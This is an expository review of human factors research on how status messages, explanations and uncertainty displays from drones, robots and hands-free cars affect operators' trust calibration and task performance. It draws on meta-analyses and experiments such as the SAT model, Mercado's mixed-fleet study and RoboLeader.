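# What Autonomous Systems Should Tell Their Operators: Effects on Trust and Performance

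## What operator trust is and what a machine can tell its operator

Robots, drones and partly self-driving cars do much of their work without anyone steering them, but most still have an operator, a person who supervises, directs or works alongside the machine and can accept, reject or override what it does. Operators cannot watch everything, and few know in detail how the software works, so they depend on displays, sounds and messages. Task-oriented communication covers the system's status, its planned actions and the reasons for them, its predictions and its limits, but not greetings or other social talk. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, are interested in such messages largely because they may affect the operator's trust.

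### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is the operator's willingness to depend on the system when the outcome is uncertain and matters. An operator doesn't need to trust a machine if they can check its every move in time, or if its failure would have no consequences.

Researchers disagree on whether trust is an attitude or a willingness. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. They say the most widely used definition is from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. When the stakes rise, an operator's willingness can fall while their attitude stays the same. For example, an operator may think equally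 well of a drone over an empty field and over a crowd, but be willing to leave it unsupervised only over the field.

Operators rely on a system when they accept its actions or advice, or leave it unsupervised. (Some researchers use "reliance" only for leaving the system unsupervised and call accepting its actions or advice "compliance.") Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Lee and See point out that operators who trust the automation and intend to use it may not have time to switch it on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on operators' workload and their confidence in their own skill.

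Finally, trustworthiness is a property of the machine. It is how well the system actually performs in the situation at hand, regardless of how the operator feels about it.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See divide the grounds for trust in automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record, reliability and predictability. Process is how it does it, including whether its algorithms suit the situation and whether the operator can understand them. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. Between people, purpose corresponds to benevolence. A machine has no goodwill, so an operator who trusts a drone because of its purpose is trusting its designers, and can do so only if someone has conveyed what the designers intended.

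Performance is the best-supported basis for trust in robots. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled earlier studies and found it more closely associated with trust than the robot's other attributes, with a correlation of 0.34. But trust that rests on performance alone is easily lost. Suppose a drone that has flown fifty missions without trouble suddenly drops thirty meters. An operator who knows only its record now has reason to doubt it, but one who also knows that the drone descends to get out of strong wind can make sense of the drop and keep trusting it. Lee and See draw the same conclusion from research on trust between people, which tends to be more stable when it has several grounds than when it has only one.

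The grounds for trust do not have to develop in a fixed order. In an experiment by Muir and Moray that Lee and See describe, operators who had read an account of what the automation was for began with a high level of faith in it, before they had any experience to justify that faith.

### Why the aim is calibrated trust

If trust and trustworthiness can change independently, more trust is not always better. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches the system's reliability in the current situation. Overtrust is more trust than that reliability warrants, and it leads to misuse, where people depend on automation they should be checking. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less trust than the reliability warrants, and it leads to disuse, where people reject automation that would have helped.

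Trust can be about right on average and still be of little use, so Lee and See add two more properties. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. An operator with poor resolution trusts a system that is right 70 percent of the time about as much as one that is right 99 percent of the time. Specificity is whether trust varies appropriately between parts of the system and over time. A drone may navigate well but recognize people badly, or recognize them well at noon and badly at dusk, so a single level of trust in the drone will be wrong for some tasks or conditions.

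People who are disposed to trust automation can still be good at catching its failures. In a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others caught 18.7 percent. Lee and See call the result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but they leave that question for further work.

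### An armed robot and a hands-free car

In 2007 the US Army sent three armed ground robots, called SWORDS, to Iraq. A soldier remotely controlled each robot and its light machine gun, so SWORDS was more a teleoperated weapon than an autonomous one. Hancock and colleagues use it as their example of trust that failed to develop. They report that soldiers never used the robot in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

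Shay (2010), in *Pandora's Box*, quotes an Army project manager as saying that an infantry division did use the robots for surveillance and guard duty, but never used their guns in combat. The reluctance also seems to have come from well above the soldiers. In *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, an executive of the manufacturer told Magnuson that the robots were standing in fixed positions because senior Army leaders had safety concerns. Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground combat systems, said that the turret had moved without a command. He added that the gun had never fired on its own, but "everybody lost confidence in it." According to Gizmodo, the manufacturer dismissed reports of a withdrawal as "an urban legend."

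This was undertrust only if the robot was more reliable than the Army believed, and Shay notes that the Army never said publicly what had happened. An operator has good reason to trust a robot less if its gun turret moves by itself. The case is solid evidence of disuse and of how much confidence an uncommanded movement can destroy. A better example of undertrust may be the paper mills that Lee and See mention, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

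A fatal collision in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024 is an example of overtrust. A Ford Mustang Mach-E traveling at 74.7 mph at night hit a Honda stopped in the center lane of a highway, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford was in BlueCruise, a hands-free mode that steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching the road. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car itself braked. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, concluded in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that the probable cause was the driver's distraction, likely by the navigation system, due to overreliance on the automation.

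The driver may not have known two facts that are relevant to what a machine should tell its operator. First, above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid phantom braking for signs and overpasses. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it did not mention this specific limit. Second, a camera watched the driver's eyes and triggered an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away repeatedly without hearing an alert, and could easily take the silence as reassurance. Nobody can say whether a plainer warning would have changed anything that night.

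### The kinds of message

Messages about a task can serve different purposes. The table groups them by purpose, with invented examples from a drone searching a hillside for a missing hiker.

| Kind | What it gives the operator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The system's present state and activity | "Searching sector 4. Battery 60%." |
| Intention | What the system will do next | "Returning to base in two minutes." |
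| Reason | Why it does this and not something else | "Headwind on the way back will double battery use." |
| Prediction | The expected result | "Sector 4 will be four-fifths complete." |
| Uncertainty | How far the system could be wrong | "Thermal camera unreliable over sun-warmed rock." |
| Request | What the system needs from the operator | "Is the shape by the tree line a person?" |

An explanation is a message that gives a reason. Statements of a system's limits, such as the missing one about stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, count as messages about uncertainty.

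Requests differ from other messages because they call for an answer, and the operator may have little attention to spare for one. In *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022), 32 people worked with a simulated robot on a cordon-and-search task. When the robot detected a person in the cordoned area, its interface prompted the participant to confirm its assessment of that person, and a "no" brought up a list of possible explanations. Task performance depended more on how busy the participants were than on whether the robot's style was directive or nondirective.

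Operators may never see information that a machine gives only on request. Wright and colleagues describe an earlier study by Fong and others in which people guided a robot through a congested area, and each side could question the other. Most participants answered the robot's questions, but none asked it any, because they thought they could infer its state from its performance. Some of them had mistaken ideas about how it worked.

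### Situation awareness, workload and the SAT model

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is going on. The standard account, published by Mica Endsley in 1995, has three levels, each building on the one before: perceiving the elements of the situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. A drone operator, for example, sees a falling battery reading and a wind arrow (level 1), understands that the drone is using power faster than planned (level 2), and foresees that it will not finish its sector (level 3).

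Workload is the mental effort a task requires. Researchers often measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate their own effort and strain. Every message takes some effort to read, but a good one may offset that effort by sparing the operator a calculation.

In the US Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) turned Endsley's scheme into a guide for designers, the SAT model. They define transparency as how well an interface lets an operator comprehend the system's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The model has one level of information for each of Endsley's levels.

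Level 1 gives the system's current state, goals and proposed actions, and so supports perception. One prototype in the report shows a vehicle's proposed route as a dashed line on a map. The line turns solid when the operator confirms the route.

Level 2 adds the reasoning and constraints behind the plan to help the operator understand it. Another design uses larger icons for vehicles that can reach a target sooner, and opacity to show how well each vehicle suits the mission. The operator can then quickly see that the planner passed over the closest vehicle because it lacks the right equipment.

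Level 3 adds predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those projections. Requests have no level of their own. The report's closest example, which it places at level 2, is a squad robot that notifies its operator when it lacks information about where it could shelter from enemy fire.

The SAT levels only loosely parallel Endsley's. Her levels describe what a person knows about the whole situation, while the SAT levels describe what an interface shows about one machine. Each of her levels also builds on the one before, whereas an operator in a hurry may do well enough with SAT levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and the likely outcome, without the reasons.

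Level 3 is also the easiest to misread. Chen and colleagues note that the same improvement in the chance of success looks slight when given as a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99, but fivefold when given as a rise in odds from 19:1 to 99:1.

### From message to performance

Most of this work assumes a causal chain in which a message improves the operator's understanding, better understanding calibrates trust, calibrated trust leads the operator to rely on the machine appropriately, and appropriate reliance improves their joint performance. Chen and colleagues describe much the same sequence and state that trust need not rise along the way. If a transparent display reveals that a system is unreliable, trust should fall.

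A machine can report its status accurately, in a code its operators understand, and still fail to inform them if they don't notice the message. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, with 1,509 people aboard, ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The ship's GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the receiver was built to signal this with one second of chirps and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high. The officers knew what the letters meant and had seen them before, but testified that they did not see them on this voyage.

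Understanding may also fail to calibrate trust. Lee and See argue that feeling shapes analysis more than analysis shapes feeling, and that hearsay can influence trust as evidence does. False alarms normally make people slower to respond to warnings, but in one study, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. In experiments that Wright and colleagues summarize, people trusted a robot more when its interface revealed more about its goals, reasons and uncertainty. This is a warning for designers, because the added trust is beneficial only if the robot deserves it.

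Trust does not always lead to reliance. Lee and See report that people are more likely to reject an automated aid than a human one, even though they say they prefer the automated kind. Sometimes the operator cannot choose whether to rely on the machine. A soldier in Iraq could have trusted SWORDS completely, and the robot would still have stayed in its fixed position.

An operator can be right about whether to rely on a machine and still get a bad result. Chen and colleagues include the case of an operator who rightly overrides a mistaken plan but replaces it with another mistaken plan. Messages can also affect performance without affecting trust. A drone's forecast that it will land in two minutes helps its operator get a fresh battery ready, whatever they think of the drone. A paragraph of reasons that arrives while the operator is guiding a rescue team can slow them down.

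## What the meta-analyses say about communication and trust

A clear status message or explanation will probably raise operators' trust ratings by a small to moderate amount, about 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations, though in some systems it will have no effect or lower them. Changes in the robot's performance shift ratings by about 0.7 standard deviations. These figures come largely from meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many earlier studies. The range for messages is a rough guess based on a few scattered results and research on other kinds of AI, because Hancock and colleagues never estimated the effect of communication by itself. It is even less certain whether messages help operators and machines perform better together.

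### How a meta-analysis pools studies

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) started with 168 articles and kept the 19 that met their criteria, as they describe in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust*, the longer Army report on their analysis. They excluded 78 articles about trust in something other than a robot, 42 that were not empirical, and 29 that either did not measure trust as an outcome or gave too little information to calculate an effect.

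The researchers next convert every usable result to an effect size, which puts results from a seven-point questionnaire and a hundred-point one on a common scale. They then average the effect sizes, usually weighting each by the inverse of its variance so that more precise studies count more. Suppose an experiment with 400 people finds an effect of 0.2, and one with 100 people finds an effect of 0.8. The variances are about 0.01 and 0.04, so the weights are 100 and 25, and the average is (100 × 0.2 + 25 × 0.8) / 125 = 0.32.

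This calculation assumes that both experiments estimate the same true effect, which is implausible because robots, tasks and messages differ too much. A random-effects model lets the true effect vary from study to study and adds the variance of the true effects to each study's own variance. If that extra variance is 0.09 in the example, the weights become 10 and 7.7, and the average rises to 0.46. Small studies count for more in this average, which is a drawback if journals published them because their results were striking.

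A meta-analysis can report two kinds of interval with its average effect. A confidence interval shows how precisely the researchers have estimated that average. A prediction interval, which is often much wider, shows where the true effect would probably fall in a new study of the same general kind, so someone building a particular system needs this one. Many meta-analyses also report I², the percentage of the variation between results that exceeds what chance would produce.

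### How to read r and d

A correlation, r, measures how closely two things vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one that is accounted for by the other, so a factor that has a correlation of 0.26 with trust accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in trust. A correlation does not show whether either one causes the other.

The other measure, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If operators who get explanations rate their trust at 5.0 on average, operators who get none rate it at 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1.25, then d is 0.4. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 66 percent of operators who got explanations would score above the other group's average, compared with 50 percent if explanations made no difference. An experiment would need about 100 people in each group to have an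 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

For two groups of equal size, the conversion from r to d is:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

When r is 0.26, this gives 0.52 / √0.9324, or about 0.54. Hancock and colleagues list both values for one result in their appendix.

The verbal labels are less dependable than the numbers because researchers use different cutoffs. Hancock and colleagues count an r of 0.25 as medium and 0.40 as large. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, call anything from 0.1 to 0.3 weak, so a correlation of 0.26 is medium in one paper and weak in the other.

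### Trust in robots: the 2011 analysis

Hancock and colleagues separately analyzed 69 correlations from 10 papers and 47 experimental effects from 11 studies. The table shows their averages, with any 95 percent confidence intervals they reported.

| Factor | r | Studies | d | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.26 (0.21 to 0.31) | 10 | 0.71 (0.53 to 0.89) | 11 |
| Robot | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.31) | 8 | 0.67 (0.48 to 0.85) | 8 |
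| Robot: performance | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 5 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Robot: attributes | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | 5 | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65) | 8 |
| Human | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.19) | 7 | −0.02 | 2 |
| Environment | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 4 | 0.47 (0.23 to 0.71) | 5 |

The experimental estimate of performance's effect on trust, a d of 0.71, rests on only two studies. Ross (2008) examined reliability. Tsui, Desai and Yanco (2010) examined robot behaviors and found that people generally trusted slower behaviors more, which is not quite the same as trusting a robot that works better. Individual effects within those two studies range from −0.26 to 1.54. The correlational estimate is nearly identical, at 0.34, which converts to a d of 0.72, but the correlations behind it are just as scattered, from −0.44 to 0.86. It is still reasonable to believe that performance matters a great deal to trust, but 0.71 is a poor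 guide to how much a given improvement in reliability would increase trust.

The two figures for robot attributes do not agree, since an r of 0.03 converts to a d of only 0.06. This is probably because "attributes" covers different things in the two halves of the analysis. Of the 22 correlations, 12 come from Ross's work on how humanlike a robot seems. One of those is −0.29, but the other 11 are fairly close to zero, between −0.07 and 0.17. Several of the experiments instead compared a robot in the same room with one that people saw remotely. People trusted the robot in the room more, with effects from 0.37 to 1.45.

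Hancock and colleagues write that the confidence interval for the correlation between environmental factors and trust includes zero, but their table gives it as 0.02 to 0.20, which excludes zero. The correlation, 0.11, is small either way. The experimental figure of 0.47 is hard to interpret because it includes comparisons between nationalities. The largest, 1.70, is the difference between Chinese and German participants' trust in a robot. Nationalities have no natural order, so the sign of such an effect depends on which group's score the researchers subtract from the other's.

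The overall averages are the least useful figures because they mix reliability, robot personality, nationality, age and many other factors, so 0.71 does not measure the effect of adding messages to a robot. Both averages are also higher than the corresponding figures for robot, human and environmental factors taken separately, which could not happen if they were simple averages of the three.

### Seven results on communication

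The 2011 analysis includes communication as one of the team factors under "environment." Hancock and colleagues did not average the communication results separately, but their appendices list all seven. The three correlations are 0.30, −0.17 and 0.20, and the four experimental effects are 0.04, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.18.

The plain average is 0.11 for the correlations and 0.12 for the experiments. These averages are only weak evidence that the effects were small, because they ignore the precision of each result and four of the seven results come from a single paper. The studies also differ considerably from the case of an operator supervising a drone. The paper with four of the results compared implicit with explicit communication in different cultures, and another tested a social robot for older adults.

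The analysis may also count some of the benefit of good messages under other factors. Hancock and colleagues class predictability as part of robot performance and list two high correlations for it, 0.48 and 0.68. A drone that announces its next move is more predictable than one that flies the same route in silence. If a study recorded only how predictable people found the robot, the analysis would count the effect of the announcement as performance. This is speculation, since both correlations come from one paper on deception detection, but it is a reason not to treat 0.12 as an upper limit.

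### Trust in robots after 2011

*Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), by Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, extends the 2011 analysis. It confirms the three broad categories of human, robot and context, and identifies significant influences on trust within each. In the 2011 analysis, human characteristics had seemed to matter little, but the researchers warned that this might only reflect a shortage of studies. There was also more work on messages by 2021, and the update's reference list includes papers on how a robot's transparency affects trust and on expressive lights that show what a mobile robot is doing.

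In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) attributes to this update a correlation of 0.45 between communication and trust. Kalluri's table, however, lists 0.45 as a single figure for all robot attributes together, while the text gives it, with the same confidence interval, for communication, transparency and warmth separately. The figure is therefore not evidence about communication in particular. Kalluri also describes the update as covering 69 studies in one place and 142 in another.

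A separate group, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), set out to follow up the 2011 analysis with newer studies in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. They screened 5,309 abstracts of papers from January 2011 to June 2020 and included 21 studies with 36 effects. They excluded many other papers that did not report the means, standard deviations or group sizes needed for the calculation.

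McKenna and colleagues found an average effect on trust of 0.36 (Hedges' g, which is d with a correction for small samples), with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.59. The prediction interval runs from −0.74 to 1.45, so the things researchers try in these experiments raise trust on average, but the next one could easily lower it. When they removed four extreme results, the average fell only to 0.33, and the prediction interval narrowed to between −0.12 and 0.78. They acknowledge that removing outliers is controversial. Two of the four were large positive effects and two were negative, so removing them did not obviously favor one conclusion.

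What interests McKenna and colleagues is vulnerability, which most definitions of trust mention and few experiments examine. They sorted the studies by what made the participant vulnerable:

- depending on a robot of uncertain competence to complete a task (0.49)
- giving a robot personal information without knowing how it would use it (0.26)
- playing an economic game with money at risk (0.26)
- working close to a large, heavy robot (0.13)

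Only the effect for robots of uncertain competence was clearly different from zero. McKenna and colleagues conclude that designers should focus on improving performance where users are unsure how reliable the robot is.

Their analysis doesn't support that advice, though it may be sensible. The four categories did not differ significantly (p = 0.53). The first category describes the participant's situation, but the experiments in it mostly varied the robot's gaze, voice or comments, or compared a robot with a tablet. After the outliers were removed, none of the experiments listed in that category had changed how well the robot worked.

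One of them is close to task-oriented communication. McKenna and colleagues describe an experiment by Sanders and others in which people shared control of a drone in a simulated emergency evacuation, and the robot's dialogue was minimal, contextual or constant. Compared with minimal communication, contextual communication raised trust by 0.18 and constant communication raised it by 0.39. These effects are modest and come from one small experiment, and McKenna and colleagues had to estimate the group sizes by dividing the total number of participants by three.

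### Explanations and trust in AI generally

Atf and Lewis asked whether people trust AI systems more when the systems are more explainable, which is a narrower question and closer to the subject of messages. They searched three databases for computer science papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both explainability and trust, and kept 90 of 1,305. Most of the systems were classifiers and other predictive models, and probably few if any of the participants supervised a moving machine, as operators do.

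The average correlation was about 0.20, which explains 4 percent of the variation in trust and converts to a d of about 0.4. Atf and Lewis call this "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their results; "weak" fits their own scale. The I² was 78 percent, so results varied across studies far more than chance would explain. The spread they report implies that the true correlation is between about 0 and 0.4 in most settings.

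Atf and Lewis give the average correlation as 0.196 in one place and 0.194 in another, with slightly different intervals, but this discrepancy is minor. A bigger problem is that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with interviews, observation and similar methods, which do not naturally produce a correlation. A correlation also does not show which variable affects the other. People who already trust a system may find its explanations clearer, in which case better explanations would raise trust by less than 0.4 standard deviations.

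An explanation can matter little when trust has another basis, as in one study that Atf and Lewis describe. Cech and Wagner worked with residents of a district of Vienna on a digital tool that calculated each person's carbon footprint. The residents appreciated the detailed account of data sources and methods, but it made little difference to them. They trusted the tool mainly because researchers had built it rather than a company trying to make money. In Lee and See's terms, the residents based their trust on the tool's purpose rather than the process that the explanation described.

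### Whether transparency improves performance

The reviews seem to disagree about whether transparency improves operators' performance, which is the reason to care about trust in the first place. Sargent and colleagues (2023) reviewed 81 studies and reported benefits from transparency. Other researchers cite this review, along with earlier ones, as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing their decisions or adding to their workload. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, found little evidence that transparency is a principle designers can apply everywhere.

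In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi was stricter about which studies to combine. She included only randomized controlled trials that put people in a situation with uncertainty and vulnerability and varied the disclosure of information about the automation. That left 46 experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. She then separated experiments that added one type of information from those that added two or more. An experiment in the first group might compare a display of the system's status with one that also shows its reasons. She pooled ten comparable studies and concluded that they did not show an average improvement in task performance.

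An average that cannot be distinguished from zero may still be compatible with a worthwhile benefit or some harm, so this result does not show that transparency has no effect. The analysis was also unfinished when Rajabiyazdi presented it in October 2023. She had not yet assessed publication bias or study quality, and had not pooled the results for trust, workload or situation awareness.

The two reviews probably disagree largely because they examined different questions. Rajabiyazdi says that Sargent and colleagues did not specify how they compared their 81 studies. Such a broad pool can reveal a small average benefit, but the average may combine studies that redesigned a whole interface with studies that added one label. Ten studies that each add one type of information test a smaller change, whose effect is harder to detect and may well be smaller.

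They also looked at different outcomes. Sargent and colleagues covered performance, workload, trust and situation awareness, while Rajabiyazdi's pooled result covers only task performance. Even within performance, using automation more accurately is different from finishing the task well.

Finally, the underlying experiments have conflicting results, so the average depends heavily on which studies a reviewer includes. Rajabiyazdi cites two in which transparency improved performance and trust calibration. In another, by Adhikari and colleagues, people who received more information performed worse but said they understood the system's reasoning better.

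In her own experiment, Rajabiyazdi asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge the condition of hydraulic components with help from a machine-learning system. The system showed how heavily it had weighted each measurement, the rules behind its decision, or both. Here too, she found no evidence that giving a rationale improved reliance, trust, task performance or workload. With only 24 people, however, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.4.

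Both reviews could be right. Transparency may help on average across many kinds of design, but the next item a designer adds to a display may not. Rajabiyazdi's comparison is closer to the decision that designer faces, though it rests on far fewer studies.

### What a pooled trust score cannot show

All the trust averages treat higher trust as the positive result, which can rank messages in the wrong order if the aim is calibrated trust.

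Suppose one search drone detects 95 percent of the people it flies over and another detects 60 percent. A cheerful, confident message raises operators' trust in both drones by 0.4 standard deviations. A frank message about each drone's detection rate raises trust in the better drone by 0.4 and lowers trust in the worse one by 0.4. A meta-analysis would record an average effect of 0.4 for the cheerful message and zero for the frank one. Yet only the frank message helps operators tell the drones apart, and the cheerful one worsens any overtrust in the worse drone.

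The real studies may contain effects of both kinds, and the averages cannot separate them. Some of the disagreement between studies might be a good sign, if trust rose for reliable systems and fell for unreliable ones. To find out, a reviewer would need to know how reliable each system was and whether trust followed reliability. Hancock and colleagues report that researchers almost always measured trust by asking people to rate their trust once, after an interaction. A single rating can't show whether trust changes when the robot's reliability does, and higher ratings may not lead to better reliance. Hancock and colleagues called for comparisons between what people believe about a robot and what it can actually do.

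Rudin and colleagues, whom Atf and Lewis quote, argue that models people can inspect don't necessarily create trust and may create distrust, because their value lies in letting people decide whether to trust them. By that standard, a weak correlation between explainability and trust doesn't necessarily mean the explanations failed. If half the systems in a sample deserved less trust than they were getting, good explanations should produce a correlation near zero.

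Kalluri's computer simulation of human-robot teams gives an extreme example of high trust with poor performance. The scenario with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust score, 73.2, and the lowest task success rate, 33.4 percent. Trust scores alone would have made that team look the best, though a simulation is not evidence about how people behave.

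## Choosing what the system should say

Suppose a drone is searching sector 4 of a hillside for a missing hiker when it turns and flies toward a ridge outside the sector. Its operator can let it continue or call it back. Under the SAT model, a designer could write the drone's message at three levels of detail, each adding to the one before.

| SAT level | What it adds to the message |
|---|---|
| 1: status and intention | "Leaving sector 4 for the eastern ridge." |
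| 2: reason | "Thermal camera shows a person-sized warm shape there." |
| 3: prediction and uncertainty | "Arrival in two minutes. A fifth of sector 4 will stay unsearched until the next battery. The shape may be a sun-warmed rock." |

The designer could also include the drone's own estimate of its ability, such as "On similar ground, four in ten such detections were people."

With level 1 alone, the operator may think the drone has malfunctioned and call it back. The operator can check the reason against what they already know. If they know that a volunteer is resting on that ridge, they can identify the warm shape. The prediction shows how the detour will affect the search, and the warning about the rock is a reason not to send a rescue team yet. But the full message is 48 words long and takes about 12 seconds to read, and the operator may have other drones to watch.

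In experiments, operators have usually judged a system's advice better when the system gave its reasons. Telling them the system's predictions or uncertainty has helped in some experiments and made no difference or done harm in others. A general statement of confidence seems to help most when operators have no other way to check the advice.

### Advice about a mixed fleet

In the most informative experiments, a system recommends plans that are sometimes wrong, and researchers measure two rates. The correct acceptance rate is the share of good recommendations that participants accept, and the correct rejection rate is the share of bad ones that they reject. Both are necessary because someone who accepts every recommendation has a perfect correct acceptance rate but never catches an error.

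*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes an experiment of this kind that Mercado and others published in 2016. Participants directed a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, planning software recommended Plan A, and the participant either accepted it or switched to Plan B. The simplest display showed only the plan. A second display added the reasons for it, such as the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic. A third also showed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed.

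Adding reasons raised correct acceptances of good plans from about 76 to 87 percent and correct rejections of bad plans from about 55 to 67 percent. Adding statements of uncertainty to the reasons barely changed correct acceptances, which rose to 89 percent, but raised correct rejections to 81 percent. Neither addition changed response times or workload on the NASA-TLX. Participants trusted the software's recommendations more with reasons and uncertainty than with the plan alone, while trust with reasons alone did not differ reliably from either.

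This test was favorable in one respect, because the supporting information was always accurate even though the recommendations could be wrong. A real drone that mistakes a rock for a person will probably also give a mistaken reason, and an operator who finds that reason plausible may be more likely to accept the error.

Stowers and others used a similar task but added predictions as a separate step between reasons and uncertainty. The software also gave the assumption behind each uncertainty, such as that the missing man would be found quickly when the length of the search was uncertain. In early results from 2016, participants accepted good recommendations most often when they saw everything and least often when they saw only the plan and the reasons. They found the display easiest to use when it included predictions but not uncertainty, and hardest when it included both. Bhaskara points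 out that these results came without statistical tests.

Stowers and others published a full account in 2020. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, list it among the studies in which more transparency led to more accurate use of automation without slowing decisions or adding to workload, and among those in which trust rose. Both fleet experiments therefore suggest that operators can make good use of reasons and specific uncertainties when they have a plan to accept or reject.

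### Watching a robot squad member

The results are weaker when operators have nothing to decide. In studies of the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated ground robot that travels with a squad of soldiers, participants mostly watched the robot and answered questions about it.

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided students into three groups of 15. The first group saw icons for the robot's current resources, such as its battery and communications. The second also saw colored zones on the map for shelling, radio jamming and rough ground, which explained why those resources changed. The third saw all of this plus a prediction of the robot's resources at the end of its route, with fainter zones marking uncertainty.

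Trust rose only in the second group, from 57.2 to 60.7 on a scale from 11 to 77. It fell slightly in the other two, from 54.6 to 52.7 with status alone and from 61.5 to 60.1 with the fullest display. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no difference between any two groups was. A second trust questionnaire, given before and after the task, showed no such pattern. Average workload did not differ reliably across the three groups (38, 37 and 41). Boyce and colleagues suggest treating the study as a pilot because each group had so few people.

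Their most useful result may come from asking participants which parts of the display had helped them. In the third group, which had the fullest display, 12 of 15 named the current status icons, and nobody named the predicted status or the uncertain zones. Only three named the zones that gave reasons, compared with 11 of 15 in the second group. The extra symbols seem to have made people fall back on the most basic information on the screen. The study added predictions and uncertainty at the same time, so it is unclear which of them had this effect.

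A later experiment by Selkowitz and others, which Bhaskara also reviews, compared four displays. The first showed only the robot's status, the second added its reasons, the third added predictions, and the fourth added uncertainty. The researchers paused the simulation when the robot met an obstacle and asked participants about its status, its reasoning and what would happen next. Participants with the third display understood the robot's reasoning better than those who saw only status and reasons. They were also better at foreseeing outcomes and trusted the robot more. Participants who also saw uncertainty did not score reliably higher than the groups with simpler displays on any of these measures. Workload was the same for all four displays.

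In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report much the same pattern from two studies. Trust rose with transparency up to a point, but adding uncertainty did not raise it further. Selkowitz and Stowers are both coauthors, so this is probably not separate evidence. The lack of a further rise in trust is not a reason to leave uncertainty out, because adding it did the most to help people reject bad plans in the experiment by Mercado and others.

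### When one more fact does harm

In an experiment with RoboLeader, software that helps one person manage several robots, telling people how old a report was seems to have made them less careful, even though this sounds like information a careful operator would want.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments. In the first, 60 people supervised a simulated convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. They also watched camera feeds for threats and read messages from a commander, some of which showed that a hazard had cleared. On each of three missions, an agent called RoboLeader suggested six detours, two of which were wrong. One group of 20 saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third saw both, along with how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report.

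The table compares these results with those of Mercado and others. The RoboLeader rates come from the average number of errors in each group.

| Experiment | Content | Correct acceptances | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and others | Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| | Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| | Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |
| RoboLeader, first experiment | Suggestion only | 93% | 46% |
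| | Suggestion and reason | 91% | 81% |
| | Suggestion, reason and age of report | 94% | 56% |

Giving a reason greatly improved participants' ability to catch bad suggestions, and adding the report's age undid most of the improvement. Eight participants accepted all six bad suggestions, and six of those eight were in the group that saw no reasons. Participants accepted nearly all the good suggestions whatever they saw. Workload did not differ reliably between groups.

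Wright and colleagues think the age of the report created ambiguity. A four-hour-old report of fog might still be accurate or might be useless, and participants could not tell which from the message. All they knew about the proposed detour was that, according to their instructions, it was at least as safe as the original route, so accepting it was the natural choice for anyone in doubt. If rejecting had been the safer option, the same ambiguity might have made people too cautious instead.

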